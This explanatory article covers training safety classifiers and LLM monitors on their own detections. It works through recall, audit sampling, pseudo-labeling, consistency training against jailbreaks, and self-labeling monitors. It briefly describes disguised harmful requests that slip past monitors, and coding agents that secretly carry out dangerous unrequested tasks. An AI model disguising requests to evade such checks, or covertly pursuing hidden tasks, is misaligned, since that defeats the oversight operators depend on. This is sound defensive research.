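# Training a detector on its own detections to catch what it misses

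## What a detector can learn from its own detections

A detector is a model that decides whether a case belongs to a target class, such as whether a message to an online service is harmful. Companies that run language models use detectors to screen incoming requests and stop those the model should not answer. Such a detector often misses much of the target class, even though most of what it flags does belong to it.

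The obvious way to reduce a detector's misses is to have people label more messages as harmful or not and train the detector on those labels. This is slow, especially for the cases the detector misses, because they are rare among ordinary messages. Self-training is an attempt to rely instead on unlabeled messages, which cost almost nothing. The developer runs the detector over a large pool of them, treats the outputs that look most reliable as correct, and trains the detector on those, with few or no new human labels.

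### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a pool of 100,000 messages contains 1,000 harmful ones. The detector flags 750 messages, of which 600 are harmful (hits) and 150 are not (false alarms). It fails to flag the other 400 harmful messages (misses).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 (hits) | 150 (false alarms) | 750 |
| Not flagged | 400 (misses) | 98,850 | 99,250 |
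| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 600 of 750, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all messages the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless in a pool like this, because the detector scores 99.45% and one that never flagged anything would score 99%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports precision and recall on the harmful class for the same reason, since only 3.6% of its training data was harmful.

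Most detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness* chooses the threshold that best balances precision and recall on held-out labeled cases. Another approach is to fix the rate of false alarms in advance, often at 1% of harmless traffic. In the pool above, 1% would mean 990 false alarms, so even a detector that caught every harmful message would have a precision of only about 50%. The example detector has a much lower false alarm rate of 0.15%.

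Lowering the threshold can catch more harmful messages without any training. Suppose a lower threshold catches 100 of the 400 misses but adds 600 false alarms. Recall rises to 70% and precision drops to 48%. Retraining has to beat this baseline, so a retrained detector that flags more messages has improved only if it catches more harmful ones than the original at the same false-alarm rate.

Recall also doesn't show which harmful messages a detector misses. A detector with 60% recall on 1,000 harmful messages could catch 560 of 600 plainly worded ones and 40 of 400 disguised ones. Its coverage, the range of kinds of harmful message it catches, would then be much narrower than the average suggests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar pattern after rewriting harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent fixed.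 Every monitor tested flagged fewer requests as the wording softened, and loosening the thresholds did not close the gap. The 400 misses are therefore probably not a random sample of the 1,000 messages, so any method that learns from a detector's hits starts with a skewed sample of what the detector should catch.

### The loop

Self-training needs anchors, which are cases that the developer assumes the detector judged correctly and uses as the reference for training on other cases. The procedure has four steps.

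1. Score the pool. The detector runs over all 100,000 messages and gives each one a score.
2. Select anchors. The usual choice is the cases with the most extreme scores. If the developer took all 750 flagged messages, one anchor in five would be a false alarm; a stricter cut should give cleaner anchors, though probably also plainer ones.
3. Train on other cases by reference to the anchors.
4. Score the pool again with the retrained detector. Some messages that used to fall below the threshold may now clear it, and the developer either stops or goes back to step 2.

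*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes the classical version of self-training. It starts with a classifier trained on a small human-labeled set. Each round moves the unlabeled cases that the classifier scores confidently into the training set, until no unlabeled cases remain or none of those left scores high enough.

Step 3 allows three different uses of an anchor.

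The developer can copy the anchors' "harmful" label to messages that resemble the anchors, or that the latest detector scores similarly, and add those messages to the training set. The copied label is a pseudo-label, a label that comes from a model instead of a person but is used in training as though it were true.

The developer can train the detector to respond to a disguised version of a message as it responded to the plain version (the anchor). The training target is the detector's output on the anchor, which is a probability for a classifier and a full written answer for a language model.

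Alternatively, the developer can copy the anchor's representation, which is the vector of internal activations that encodes a case. The developer trains the model until the missed message produces activations close to the anchor's. The training objective need not include the verdict, which changes only because the later layers now receive a similar input.

The second use is called consistency training, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines as training a model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. The third use is also called consistency training when the pair is a plain message and its altered version.

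### When a refusal counts as a detection

A language model with safety training is also a detector if we count its refusals as flags. A harmful request that it refuses is a hit, a harmful request that it answers is a miss, and a harmless request that it refuses is a false alarm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats refusal this way in 15 models and compares it, at a matched false-alarm rate, with monitors that read the models' activations.

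The typical miss here is a jailbreak, a harmful request disguised as something like a role-play or a hypothetical. The model refuses the same request in plain words, so that refusal can be used as the training target for the disguised version. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, pairs each with a jailbroken version, and trains the model to respond to the jailbroken version with the same refusal it gives the plain one.

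A refusal is harder to define than a classifier's verdict, though, because it is a piece of text and somebody has to decide what counts. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict their own refusals and then checked the predictions. Many answers declined one part of a request and helped with another. When Gondil stopped counting those as refusals, measured accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models and by 0.3 for Llama, which tends to refuse outright or not at all. The same model may also refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Karne sampled eight answers to every request and counted the request as answered if any of them complied, which is a defensible but strict rule.

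Refusing a request and recognizing it as harmful are separate processes inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal judgment of harm. Training that produces more refusals might therefore not make the model any better at recognizing harmful requests.

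Evidence about refusal, or about other behavior such as sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), applies to classifiers only by analogy. Karne's experiments give the analogy some support. The language model and the classifiers guarding it missed largely the same requests, and Karne traced both failures to the systems treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. But a training method that works on a large language model can draw on the model's extensive pretraining, which a small classifier may lack.

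### Where the idea comes from

Training a detector on its own detections is a much older idea than language models. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analyzed a machine for detecting an unknown, fixed pattern that recurs at random. One version had a teacher, and the other used "its own output instead of a teacher". Scudder proved that only the version with a teacher converges to the optimal detector, although the other performs almost as well in any practical case.

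Thirty years later, David Yarowsky applied the idea to words with two meanings in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995). One was "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory, and he had 7,538 unlabeled uses of it. He started with two seed words, labeling uses near "life" as living plants (82 of them) and uses near "manufacturing" as factories (106), which left 98% unlabeled. A classifier trained on those 188 examples picked up further cues, such as "animal" for the living sense and "equipment" for the factory sense. It then labeled the uses it could classify with high probability and trained again on the larger set. By the end, broader cues like "growth" and "car" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list of cues.

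Yarowsky also used the fact that a word occurring several times in one text nearly always keeps the same meaning. When the classifier recognized one use of a word, the method could therefore apply the same label to uses in that text that the classifier had not recognized, and learn new cues from them. Over twelve words the method averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labeled data and 63.9% for always guessing the more common meaning. The comparison with hand-labeled training slightly favors the method, because the hand-labeled version did not use the document rule. Without that rule, the method reached 95.5% with the best choice of seeds.

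Yarowsky's results depended on the seed words. With one seed word per meaning, accuracy on "sake" (benefit or drink) was 59.6%, below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common meaning. Seeds taken from a dictionary definition raised accuracy to 95.8%. Yarowsky also warned that a strong cue could become entrenched as a sign of the wrong meaning, an early description of what researchers now call confirmation bias. To partly guard against this, the algorithm returned a case to the unlabeled pool whenever the probability of its label fell back below the threshold.

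Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, generalized the idea of borrowing labels across two kinds of evidence. Their task was to find course home pages among 1,051 university web pages. One classifier used the words on the page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Both started from the same 12 labeled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled the few pages it classified with the most confidence and added them to the shared training set. Averaged over five random splits, the error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links may contain too few words.

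Co-training can work because a page with an obvious link may have unremarkable text, so a case that is easy for the link classifier can be hard and informative for the page classifier. Blum and Mitchell proved that if the two kinds of evidence are independent given the true label, and the class is learnable from randomly mislabeled data, then unlabeled cases alone can raise a weak initial predictor to any accuracy. Independence matters because one classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the other's training data, and random noise averages out. Blum and Mitchell added that the theorem could also be a reason to doubt the independence assumption. Later theory treats co-training as one instance of expansion, the property that wrongly labeled or unlabeled cases have many correctly labeled neighbors.

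Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, dropped the second kind of evidence. A neural network trained on labeled and unlabeled images together, using its own most probable class as the label for each unlabeled image and recomputing that label at every update. Lee gave these labels no weight at the start and raised the weight gradually, so that the poor early guesses counted for little. With 600 labeled images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, credit Lee with the first use of the method in deep learning for vision. Lee argued that training a network on its own best guesses pushes its predictions toward certainty, which moves the boundary between classes into regions with few cases. That helps when each class forms its own cluster. Digits do this fairly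 well, and Lee's labeled sets held equal numbers of each digit. Disguised harmful messages, by contrast, are rare, and people write many of them to resemble harmless ones.

### The puzzle

If the developer in the running example skipped selecting anchors and trained a new detector on all 100,000 of the old one's verdicts, the 400 misses would enter the training set marked "harmless" and the 150 false alarms would be marked "harmful". A new detector that successfully learned these labels would reproduce both sets of errors. Amini and colleagues make the general point that pseudo-labeling every case at once produces a classifier that performs identically to the first.

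Consistency training has a similar limit. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) reduced both faults by training models on their own answers to plain prompts. They say this makes existing good behavior more robust but teaches no new good behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises the concern that it may also make existing bad behavior more robust.

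Yet Yarowsky's classifier learned cues that nobody had given it. Some of what it gained came from the unlabeled text and some from the rule about documents. A modern detector may also already encode the relevant difference without using it in its verdict. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) fitted a probe, a small add-on classifier, that recovered violations safety classifiers had missed, and suggests that the probe drew on features left over from broad pretraining. But that probe learned from labeled examples, whereas self-training relies mostly on the detector's own verdicts. Since a detector cannot supply knowledge it lacks, this leaves open what the training adds.

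## Estimating the misses and choosing the anchors

Before training a detector on its own detections, a developer needs to estimate how much it misses. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the training helped. Misses are hard to estimate because reviewers mostly look at what the detector flagged. In the example pool of 100,000 messages, the 400 misses are among 99,250 unflagged messages that nobody has had a reason to read.

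### Verification bias

Suppose reviewers check all 750 flagged messages and a random tenth of the rest. They confirm 600 hits and find about 40 misses. If they calculate recall from the checked messages alone, they get 600 of 640, or 94%, when the true recall is 60%. Begg and Greenes described this error in 1983 for medical tests, where it is called verification bias. It is common because patients with an abnormal scan usually get a biopsy and patients with a normal one usually don't.

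The fix is to divide each count by the share of its group that reviewers checked. The 600 hits stay at 600, the 40 misses become 400, and recall is 60%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a few cases can change the corrected recall substantially. In their hypothetical screening program, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan, 75 of those get a biopsy, and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 get a biopsy and 5 have cancer. The naive recall is 50 of 55, or 91%, and the corrected recall is 57%. If those 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test whose corrected recall was 100%. One missed case among the people checked would have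 cut it to 70%.

The correction also assumes that only the test result influenced which messages were checked. This assumption fails if reviewers open unflagged messages because a user complained. Those messages are more likely to be harmful than a typical unflagged one, so scaling up from them would overstate the number of misses.

### How large an audit has to be

An audit set avoids this problem. It is a random sample of cases that people label and the developer never trains on. Suppose reviewers have checked the 750 flagged messages and now draw 2,000 of the 99,250 unflagged ones at random. They should find about 8 misses. Each represents about 50 messages, so the estimate is 397 misses and a recall of 60%.

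A count of 8 gives an imprecise estimate. The count's 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, which corresponds to 171 to 782 misses in the pool and a recall between 43% and 78%. An audit of this size is too small to reliably distinguish a detector with 60% recall from one with 70%. Labeling 8,000 messages instead would halve the width of the recall interval, to roughly 52% to 69%.

### Sampling by score

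Most of the 2,000 labels go to messages that are obviously harmless. Reviewers can get a better estimate from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, usually just below the threshold, and then reweighting the results.

Suppose the 5,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores contain 300 of the 400 misses, and the other 94,250 contain 100. Reviewers label 1,000 messages from each group. In the first group they should find about 60 misses, each representing 5 messages. In the second group they should find about one, representing 94. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 140 to about 100.

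Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring group. In about one audit in three, reviewers would find no misses there, and the recall estimate would be 67% with a misleadingly narrow interval. Skipping the group would be worse, because the estimate would then settle at 67% no matter how many messages the reviewers labeled.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps low-scoring items in the sample. The estimate then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. In the paper's simulations, relying too heavily on the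 scores, by raising them to a power much above 2, sharply reduced the precision of the estimate.

How much this helps depends on how well the scores track the errors. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 cases from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, though recall was 95%, an easy case. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines score-based sampling with fixed strata to estimate classifiers' error rates. With 100 labels on handwritten digits, the mean squared error was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores led to the wrong cases being sampled, but adding strata fixed the problem.

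Labeling mistakes matter more here than in most datasets. If reviewers wrongly mark 4 in every 1,000 harmless messages as harmful, the apparent number of misses in the example doubles and measured recall falls to 43%. Overlooking a tenth of the real misses would only raise it to about 63%. Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model as the labeler, therefore tune it mainly to avoid false positives. When those become too common, they correct the measured rate with a standard formula:

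true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of harmless items that the labeler marks as violating, and *r* is the share of violating items that it catches. Both estimates have to come from a sample drawn the same way as the audit, because a labeler may do worse on the content that is hard for the detector.

### Unflagged does not mean harmless

Even a large audit leaves most of the 99,250 unflagged messages unlabeled, and the developer can't mark them all harmless. Positive-unlabeled learning methods handle this situation by training a classifier on known positive cases and on unlabeled cases that could belong to either class.

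The simplest version comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives, so that every positive has the same chance *c* of carrying a label. The chance that a case *x* has a label is then the chance that it is positive multiplied by *c*, which rearranges to

p(positive | *x*) = p(labeled | *x*) / *c*

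A developer can estimate the numerator by training an ordinary classifier to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones. The classifier's average output on held-out labeled positives estimates *c*, because a case that is certainly positive has a label with probability *c*. In an artificial example where 20% of positives had labels, the estimate was 19.3%. Each unlabeled case can then enter training twice, once as a positive with a small weight and once as a negative with the remaining weight. In the example pool, the positive weights should average 0.4%.

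A detector's hits don't meet this assumption. The detector flags a message because of its content, so its hits are the harmful messages it scores as most harmful. If the hits did meet the assumption, *c* would be the detector's recall and nobody would need an audit. But a new classifier trained to separate the 750 flagged messages from the rest could learn the detector's rule and output nearly 1 on everything flagged. The estimate of *c* would then be close to 100%, whatever the true recall. The 150 false alarms break a second assumption, that every labeled case is positive.

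Researchers have known for some time that labeled positives tend to be the easy ones. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that they may be "more obviously positive" than the rest. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a model in which a positive case is less likely to have a label the more it resembles a negative one, as when doctors fail to diagnose a disease with few symptoms. This model fits disguised harmful requests fairly well, because they resemble harmless ones.

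The usual correction weights each labeled positive by one over its chance of being labeled. In the previous section's example, the detector catches 560 of 600 plain messages and 40 of 400 disguised ones, so disguised messages make up 7% of the hits but 40% of the harmful class. Weighting each plain hit by 600/560, or about 1.07, and each disguised hit by 400/40, or 10, restores the true proportions.

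*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on data with deliberately uneven labeling. Adding it to a standard positive-unlabeled method raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits and from 82.5% to 83.3% on small photographs. On Alzheimer's data the gain was only 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

The weights are hard to find for a detector. In the example, they came from knowing how many disguised messages the detector misses, which takes an audit. Wang and colleagues use a neural network to estimate each case's chance of being labeled, and they have to keep it from settling on the degenerate answer of 1 for every labeled case and 0 for every unlabeled one. But that answer is correct for a detector with a fixed threshold, which either always flags a given message or never does. Weighting can therefore work only across broad groups such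 as "disguised", and only if the messages the detector catches in a group resemble the ones it misses.

It also needs at least some hits in every group. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) give the example of security blocklists that mostly contain widely known threats, and they state that their method requires every positive to have some chance of being labeled. If the detector has never caught a request written in a particular cipher, there is no hit to give extra weight to.

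### Choosing the anchors

The same bias affects the choice of anchors. A developer wants the anchors to be nearly all harmful and to cover many kinds of harmful message, but most ways of excluding harmless messages also reduce that variety.

Keeping only the highest-scoring detections takes no extra work and usually removes false alarms, but it also removes the unusual hits. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this in driving images, where rare kinds of object get low scores and so drop out of the pseudo-labels. A very strict cutoff also relies heavily on scores that may be wrong, as Amini and colleagues point out. One remedy in their survey is to begin with the top fifth of the scores and add another fifth each round, so that the detector learns from easy cases before harder ones. The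 main concern then becomes noise in the less certain labels used in later rounds.

Agreement between different models can be a stricter filter than a high score. Suppose a second detector has the same strengths and weaknesses as the first, but within each kind of message its errors are independent of the first's. Both would flag about 523 plain messages and only 4 disguised ones, with almost no shared false alarms. Requiring agreement would therefore give excellent precision but lose nearly all the disguised anchors. If the two detectors made identical errors, agreement would filter out nothing. Real models are probably somewhere in between, given Karne's finding that a language model and the classifiers guarding it missed largely the same requests.

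The messages that only the second detector flags are more useful to the first. In the independent case, about 73 of these messages are harmful, including 36 disguised ones, and 150 are false alarms. Co-training relies on this kind of disagreement, but here two-thirds of the labels the first detector would take from the second would be wrong.

Another way to measure agreement, which takes less compute, is to compare one model's outputs on several altered copies of the same case. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues treat a detection as more reliable if the model still makes it after blurring, added noise and mirroring, and they use such detections to correct mistakes in human labels. The equivalent for text would be paraphrasing. After paraphrasing, the detector should be more likely to still catch a plainly worded threat than a request it first caught because of one telling phrase, so this filter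 probably favors plain cases as well.

Having reviewers check all 750 flagged messages avoids the trade-off among the hits, because it removes the 150 false alarms and keeps all 40 disguised hits. But it can't add a kind of message that the detector never flags. If reviewers instead labeled 750 messages from the high-scoring unflagged group, they would find about 45 misses. Those would make better training cases than most hits, but the developer would have to pay for new human labels and keep them separate from the audit set.

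The last option is to start from a plain request that the detector handles correctly and write disguised versions of it. Each version keeps the plain request's label, whatever score the detector gives it. Precision depends on whether the rewriting preserves the intent, because turning a request for instructions into a request for a story can make it harmless. Variety is limited to the disguises that the developer or a model comes up with. To use a disguised message from real traffic, somebody has to notice it first and then reconstruct its plain version.

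### How many misses are within reach

*Regime-Conditional Verification* measured how many of a classifier's misses can be detected from its internal activations. It tested three safety classifiers on two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, in which each item is a prompt with a model's response. A language model labeled all 28,130 items according to a written safety policy, and the paper treated these labels as correct. They matched the datasets' human labels on 92% and 93% of items.

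The method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains two probes on its activations. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. When the estimate exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict. For comparison, the study also trained probes on the classifier's score alone.

| Classifier and dataset | Misses recovered from activations | Misses recovered from score alone | False-alarm rate, before and after (activations) |
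|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 70% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 22% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 6% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 55% | 45% | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 35% | 10% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29% | 3% | 3.8% → 2.6% |

The scores from Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard were little help in finding their misses, because many of the misses had confident "safe" scores. An audit concentrated just below the threshold, or a rule that picks new training cases by score, would rarely find these. The activations held much more information about which cases the models had missed.

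The recovery figures are somewhat overstated because they don't subtract hits that the system wrongly reversed. Overall agreement with the policy still rose in all six combinations, while agreement with the human labels rose in four and fell in two. Some of the misses were also due to differences in policy, since the written policy counted a mere promise to help with a harmful request as unsafe and two of the classifiers had never learned that rule.

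The false alarms would matter more in ordinary traffic. Beaver's misses alone made up nearly a fifth of the PKU-SafeRLHF items, whereas only 1% of the example pool is harmful. If the Llama-Guard-3 result on PKU-SafeRLHF held for that pool, the system would recover about 280 of the 400 misses and add about 3,100 false alarms. Requiring more certainty before reversing a "safe" verdict would reduce the false alarms but also recover fewer misses.

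## Relabeling missed cases with the detector's own predictions

The probes in *Regime-Conditional Verification* could find misses because they were trained on labeled examples of the classifiers' mistakes. A developer who wants to avoid that labeling can train the detector on its own labels for the pool. But the missed messages need the label "harmful", which is hard to get from a detector that has just scored them as harmless.

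### The basic algorithm

In the classical self-training loop, the detector starts from human-labeled cases and adds pseudo-labels round by round. For a detector with two classes, Amini and colleagues describe two thresholds. Cases above the upper one get the pseudo-label "harmful", cases below the lower one get "harmless", and everything in between stays unlabeled. The detector then retrains on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together, which means minimizing

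loss = (average loss on human labels) + γ × (average loss on pseudo-labels) + penalty

The loss on a single case is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the case's label. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero. γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count, and the penalty discourages extreme weights. With no human labels, the first term disappears, and nothing in the loss corrects the detector when its pseudo-labels are wrong.

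The upper threshold is normally stricter than the flagging threshold, so no missed case can be labeled "harmful" in the first round, and a missed case with a very low score enters training as "harmless". Later rounds can fix this only if training on other cases happens to raise its score. Successful versions of the algorithm therefore usually give the labeler more information or more computation than the learner gets for the same case.

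### Giving the labeler an advantage

One option is to have the network predict the labels from a cleaner view of the input than the one it learns from. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) does this with images. The network classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabeled image, such as one that is flipped or slightly shifted. If it gives the top class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the network is trained to predict it from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. With 250 labeled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for Lee's pseudo-labeling, where the network labels and learns from the same view.

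In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020) used one network, the teacher, to label undistorted images from a collection of 300 million. A second network, the student, was at least as large and learned those labels from distorted copies of the images, with parts of the network randomly switched off. The student then became the next teacher. After three cycles, their largest network scored 88.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, up from 85.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. The ImageNet-A result is closer to what a detector's developer wants, since difficult photographs are the image equivalent of the cases a detector misses. But people write disguised requests to get past a detector, and random distortions may not resemble what they write. Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues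 (2024), in *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training*, also point out that students often overfit to the teacher's wrong labels, which limits the gains from further cycles.

Later variants of FixMatch mostly changed which pseudo-labels to trust. A fixed cutoff can discard many correct labels or admit many wrong ones, so Dash (2021) adjusts the cutoff during training. MarginMatch also requires that the model favored the same label over earlier passes through the data. MultiMatch gives the model three output layers and weights each pseudo-label by how much the layers agree.

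Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) tried FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch on a small classifier of harmful prompts in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*. They had about 77,000 training prompts but used labels for only 200 or 2,000 of them. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Training method | F1, 200 labels | F1, 2,000 labels |
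|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.748 | 0.828 |
| FixMatch, prompts translated and back | 0.746 | 0.846 |
| FixMatch, prompts rewritten by a language model | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| MultiMatch, prompts rewritten by a language model | 0.795 | 0.856 |

Using all the labels gave 0.870. With 200 labels, translating prompts into another language and back did not improve FixMatch, but it raised MultiMatch to 0.780 and MarginMatch to 0.767. Having a model rewrite the prompts worked better for all three methods. The model was told to replace harmful phrases with alternatives that kept the intent, so its output was closer to a disguised version of the prompt. These gains hold for test prompts from the same source as the unlabeled pool. On a separate set of prompts from OpenAI, MultiMatch with 2,000 labels scored 0.585, well below the 0.659 from human labels alone. Dinută and colleagues suggest that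 the unlabeled pool was not diverse enough.

Repeated votes can also help the labeler. In *AutoMalDesc*, Apostu, Preda and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B to recognize malicious scripts from 900 expert-labeled examples, then used it to label 157,126 more. They kept a label only if the model repeated it at three temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and gave it a probability of at least 90%. These requirements and some smaller checks left 101,277 scripts.

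The expert labels raised accuracy from 83.1% to 89.3%, and the self-labeled scripts raised it to 91.5%. The second model corrected 110 of the first one's false alarms and 49 of its misses. The net gain was only about 80 of the 3,636 test scripts, so the second model must also have made about 80 new errors. Some of the gain may have come from the trainable add-on to the model, which Apostu and colleagues also doubled in size.

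### Labels from longer reasoning

A language model usually gives a more accurate verdict when it reasons in writing first than when it answers immediately. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) use this difference in accuracy to train a detector without labels.

The detectors are mainly Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, which can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the prompt describes what to flag and the model answers with a single token, "1" or "0". The score is the probability of "1" relative to "0". With reasoning on, the model reasons about the case, then gives a score from 0 to 100. Many of the tests use transcripts of AI agents working on coding tasks, where the detector must decide whether the agent also did something dangerous that nobody had requested.

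In the self-labeling procedure, the current model first labels the whole dataset with reasoning on. The same model is then trained to give those verdicts in one token, with the loss computed on that token alone. The newly trained model relabels the dataset, and the cycle repeats. Performance improved in each of five rounds and approached that of a model trained on the true labels.

The improvement from the first round is easy to explain, since the model's fast verdicts are trained to match its better slow ones. Further rounds help only if the slow verdicts also improve, because otherwise the labels would stay the same quality. Martin and Roger found that the slow verdicts do improve, although the training data contains no reasoning.

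The clearest figure for this comes from a separate, supervised experiment that trained Qwen3-8B on one-token answers with correct labels for cyber harm (requests for help with things like hacking or fraud). With reasoning on, the model's AUC, the chance that a random target case scores higher than a random non-target case, rose from 0.84 to 0.94. This result doesn't measure what self-labeling can achieve, because the model learned from true labels.

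The improvement seems to have come from making the model do reliably what it could already do some of the time. Before training, the model identified an agent's hidden task in only some of eight attempts at the same transcript. After training, it identified the task in nearly all of them, and was more likely to give a high score once it had. A missed case that the model never catches, however long it reasons, would still get the wrong label.

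The experiments cover few tasks and mostly one family of models. The results for the loop are also averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether the detector's coverage widened. A higher average could come from ranking the obvious cases better.

Martin and Roger found two ways training on a single classification task can go wrong. In both, the model infers the task from the training data and neglects the prompt.

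The first problem is called "overflowing". After training on the question "Is this a cyber attack?", the model also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, which the question doesn't cover. The second is called "sticking". When the trained model was asked whether the user was French in the same kind of conversations, it kept answering yes for the harmful ones. The untrained model had answered this question correctly.

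Following the classification training with ordinary instruction-following training largely fixed both problems, though it slightly reduced classification performance. The order matters because each classification example contributes one token to the loss, while an ordinary answer in their data averaged about 4,000. Simply mixing the two kinds of data gave the classification examples too little influence. Giving those examples much more weight also worked.

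Both failures appeared after training on correct labels. Overflowing could be worse in a self-labeling loop, because the same model would also label the data for the next round. A model with a broader idea of harm might catch some real misses, but it would also mislabel out-of-scope messages as harmful.

### The base-rate problem

AUC doesn't depend on how rare the target class is, but the accuracy of new "harmful" labels does. Suppose the developer in the running example uses a slower, more careful second look to relabel all 99,250 unflagged messages. It recovers 70% of the 400 misses, or 280, and wrongly relabels a small share of the 98,850 harmless messages as harmful.

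| False-alarm rate of the second look | Misses relabeled "harmful" | Harmless messages relabeled "harmful" | Share of new "harmful" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 280 | 989 | 22% |
| 0.2% | 280 | 198 | 59% |
| 0.05% | 280 | 49 | 85% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.2%, two in five of the new labels would be wrong. Adding them to the 750 original detections would lower the share of correct labels among all the positives from 80% to 72%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, that share would instead rise slightly, to 82%. For 90% of the new labels to be right, the second look could mislabel only about one harmless message in 3,200.

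On a test set that is half harmful, the same second look with a 0.2% false-alarm rate would be right about 99.7% of the cases it labeled "harmful". Half of the scripts in AutoMalDesc's test set were malicious, so its results are a poor guide to how self-labeling would work on ordinary traffic.

Reasoning can make this problem worse. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared safety classifiers with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but the paper's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model still flagged 15.3% of safe content on average at its default threshold. At a stricter threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. If those rates held for the misses in the example pool, only 5% of the new "harmful" labels would be right with reasoning, and 14% without. Both figures are probably optimistic, since misses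 are harder to detect than the average harmful case.

The cause was overconfidence. In one example, the probability that a safe message was unsafe started at 9% and climbed to 99% as the model reasoned. Once errors score as high as correct detections, no threshold can separate them. Martin and Roger use scores that the model states in words, with reasoning on. Chegini and colleagues found that such scores can also fail when few false alarms are allowed. In their tests of QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, stated scores gave zero recall at a 1% false alarm rate on four of nine safety datasets, even with reasoning on.

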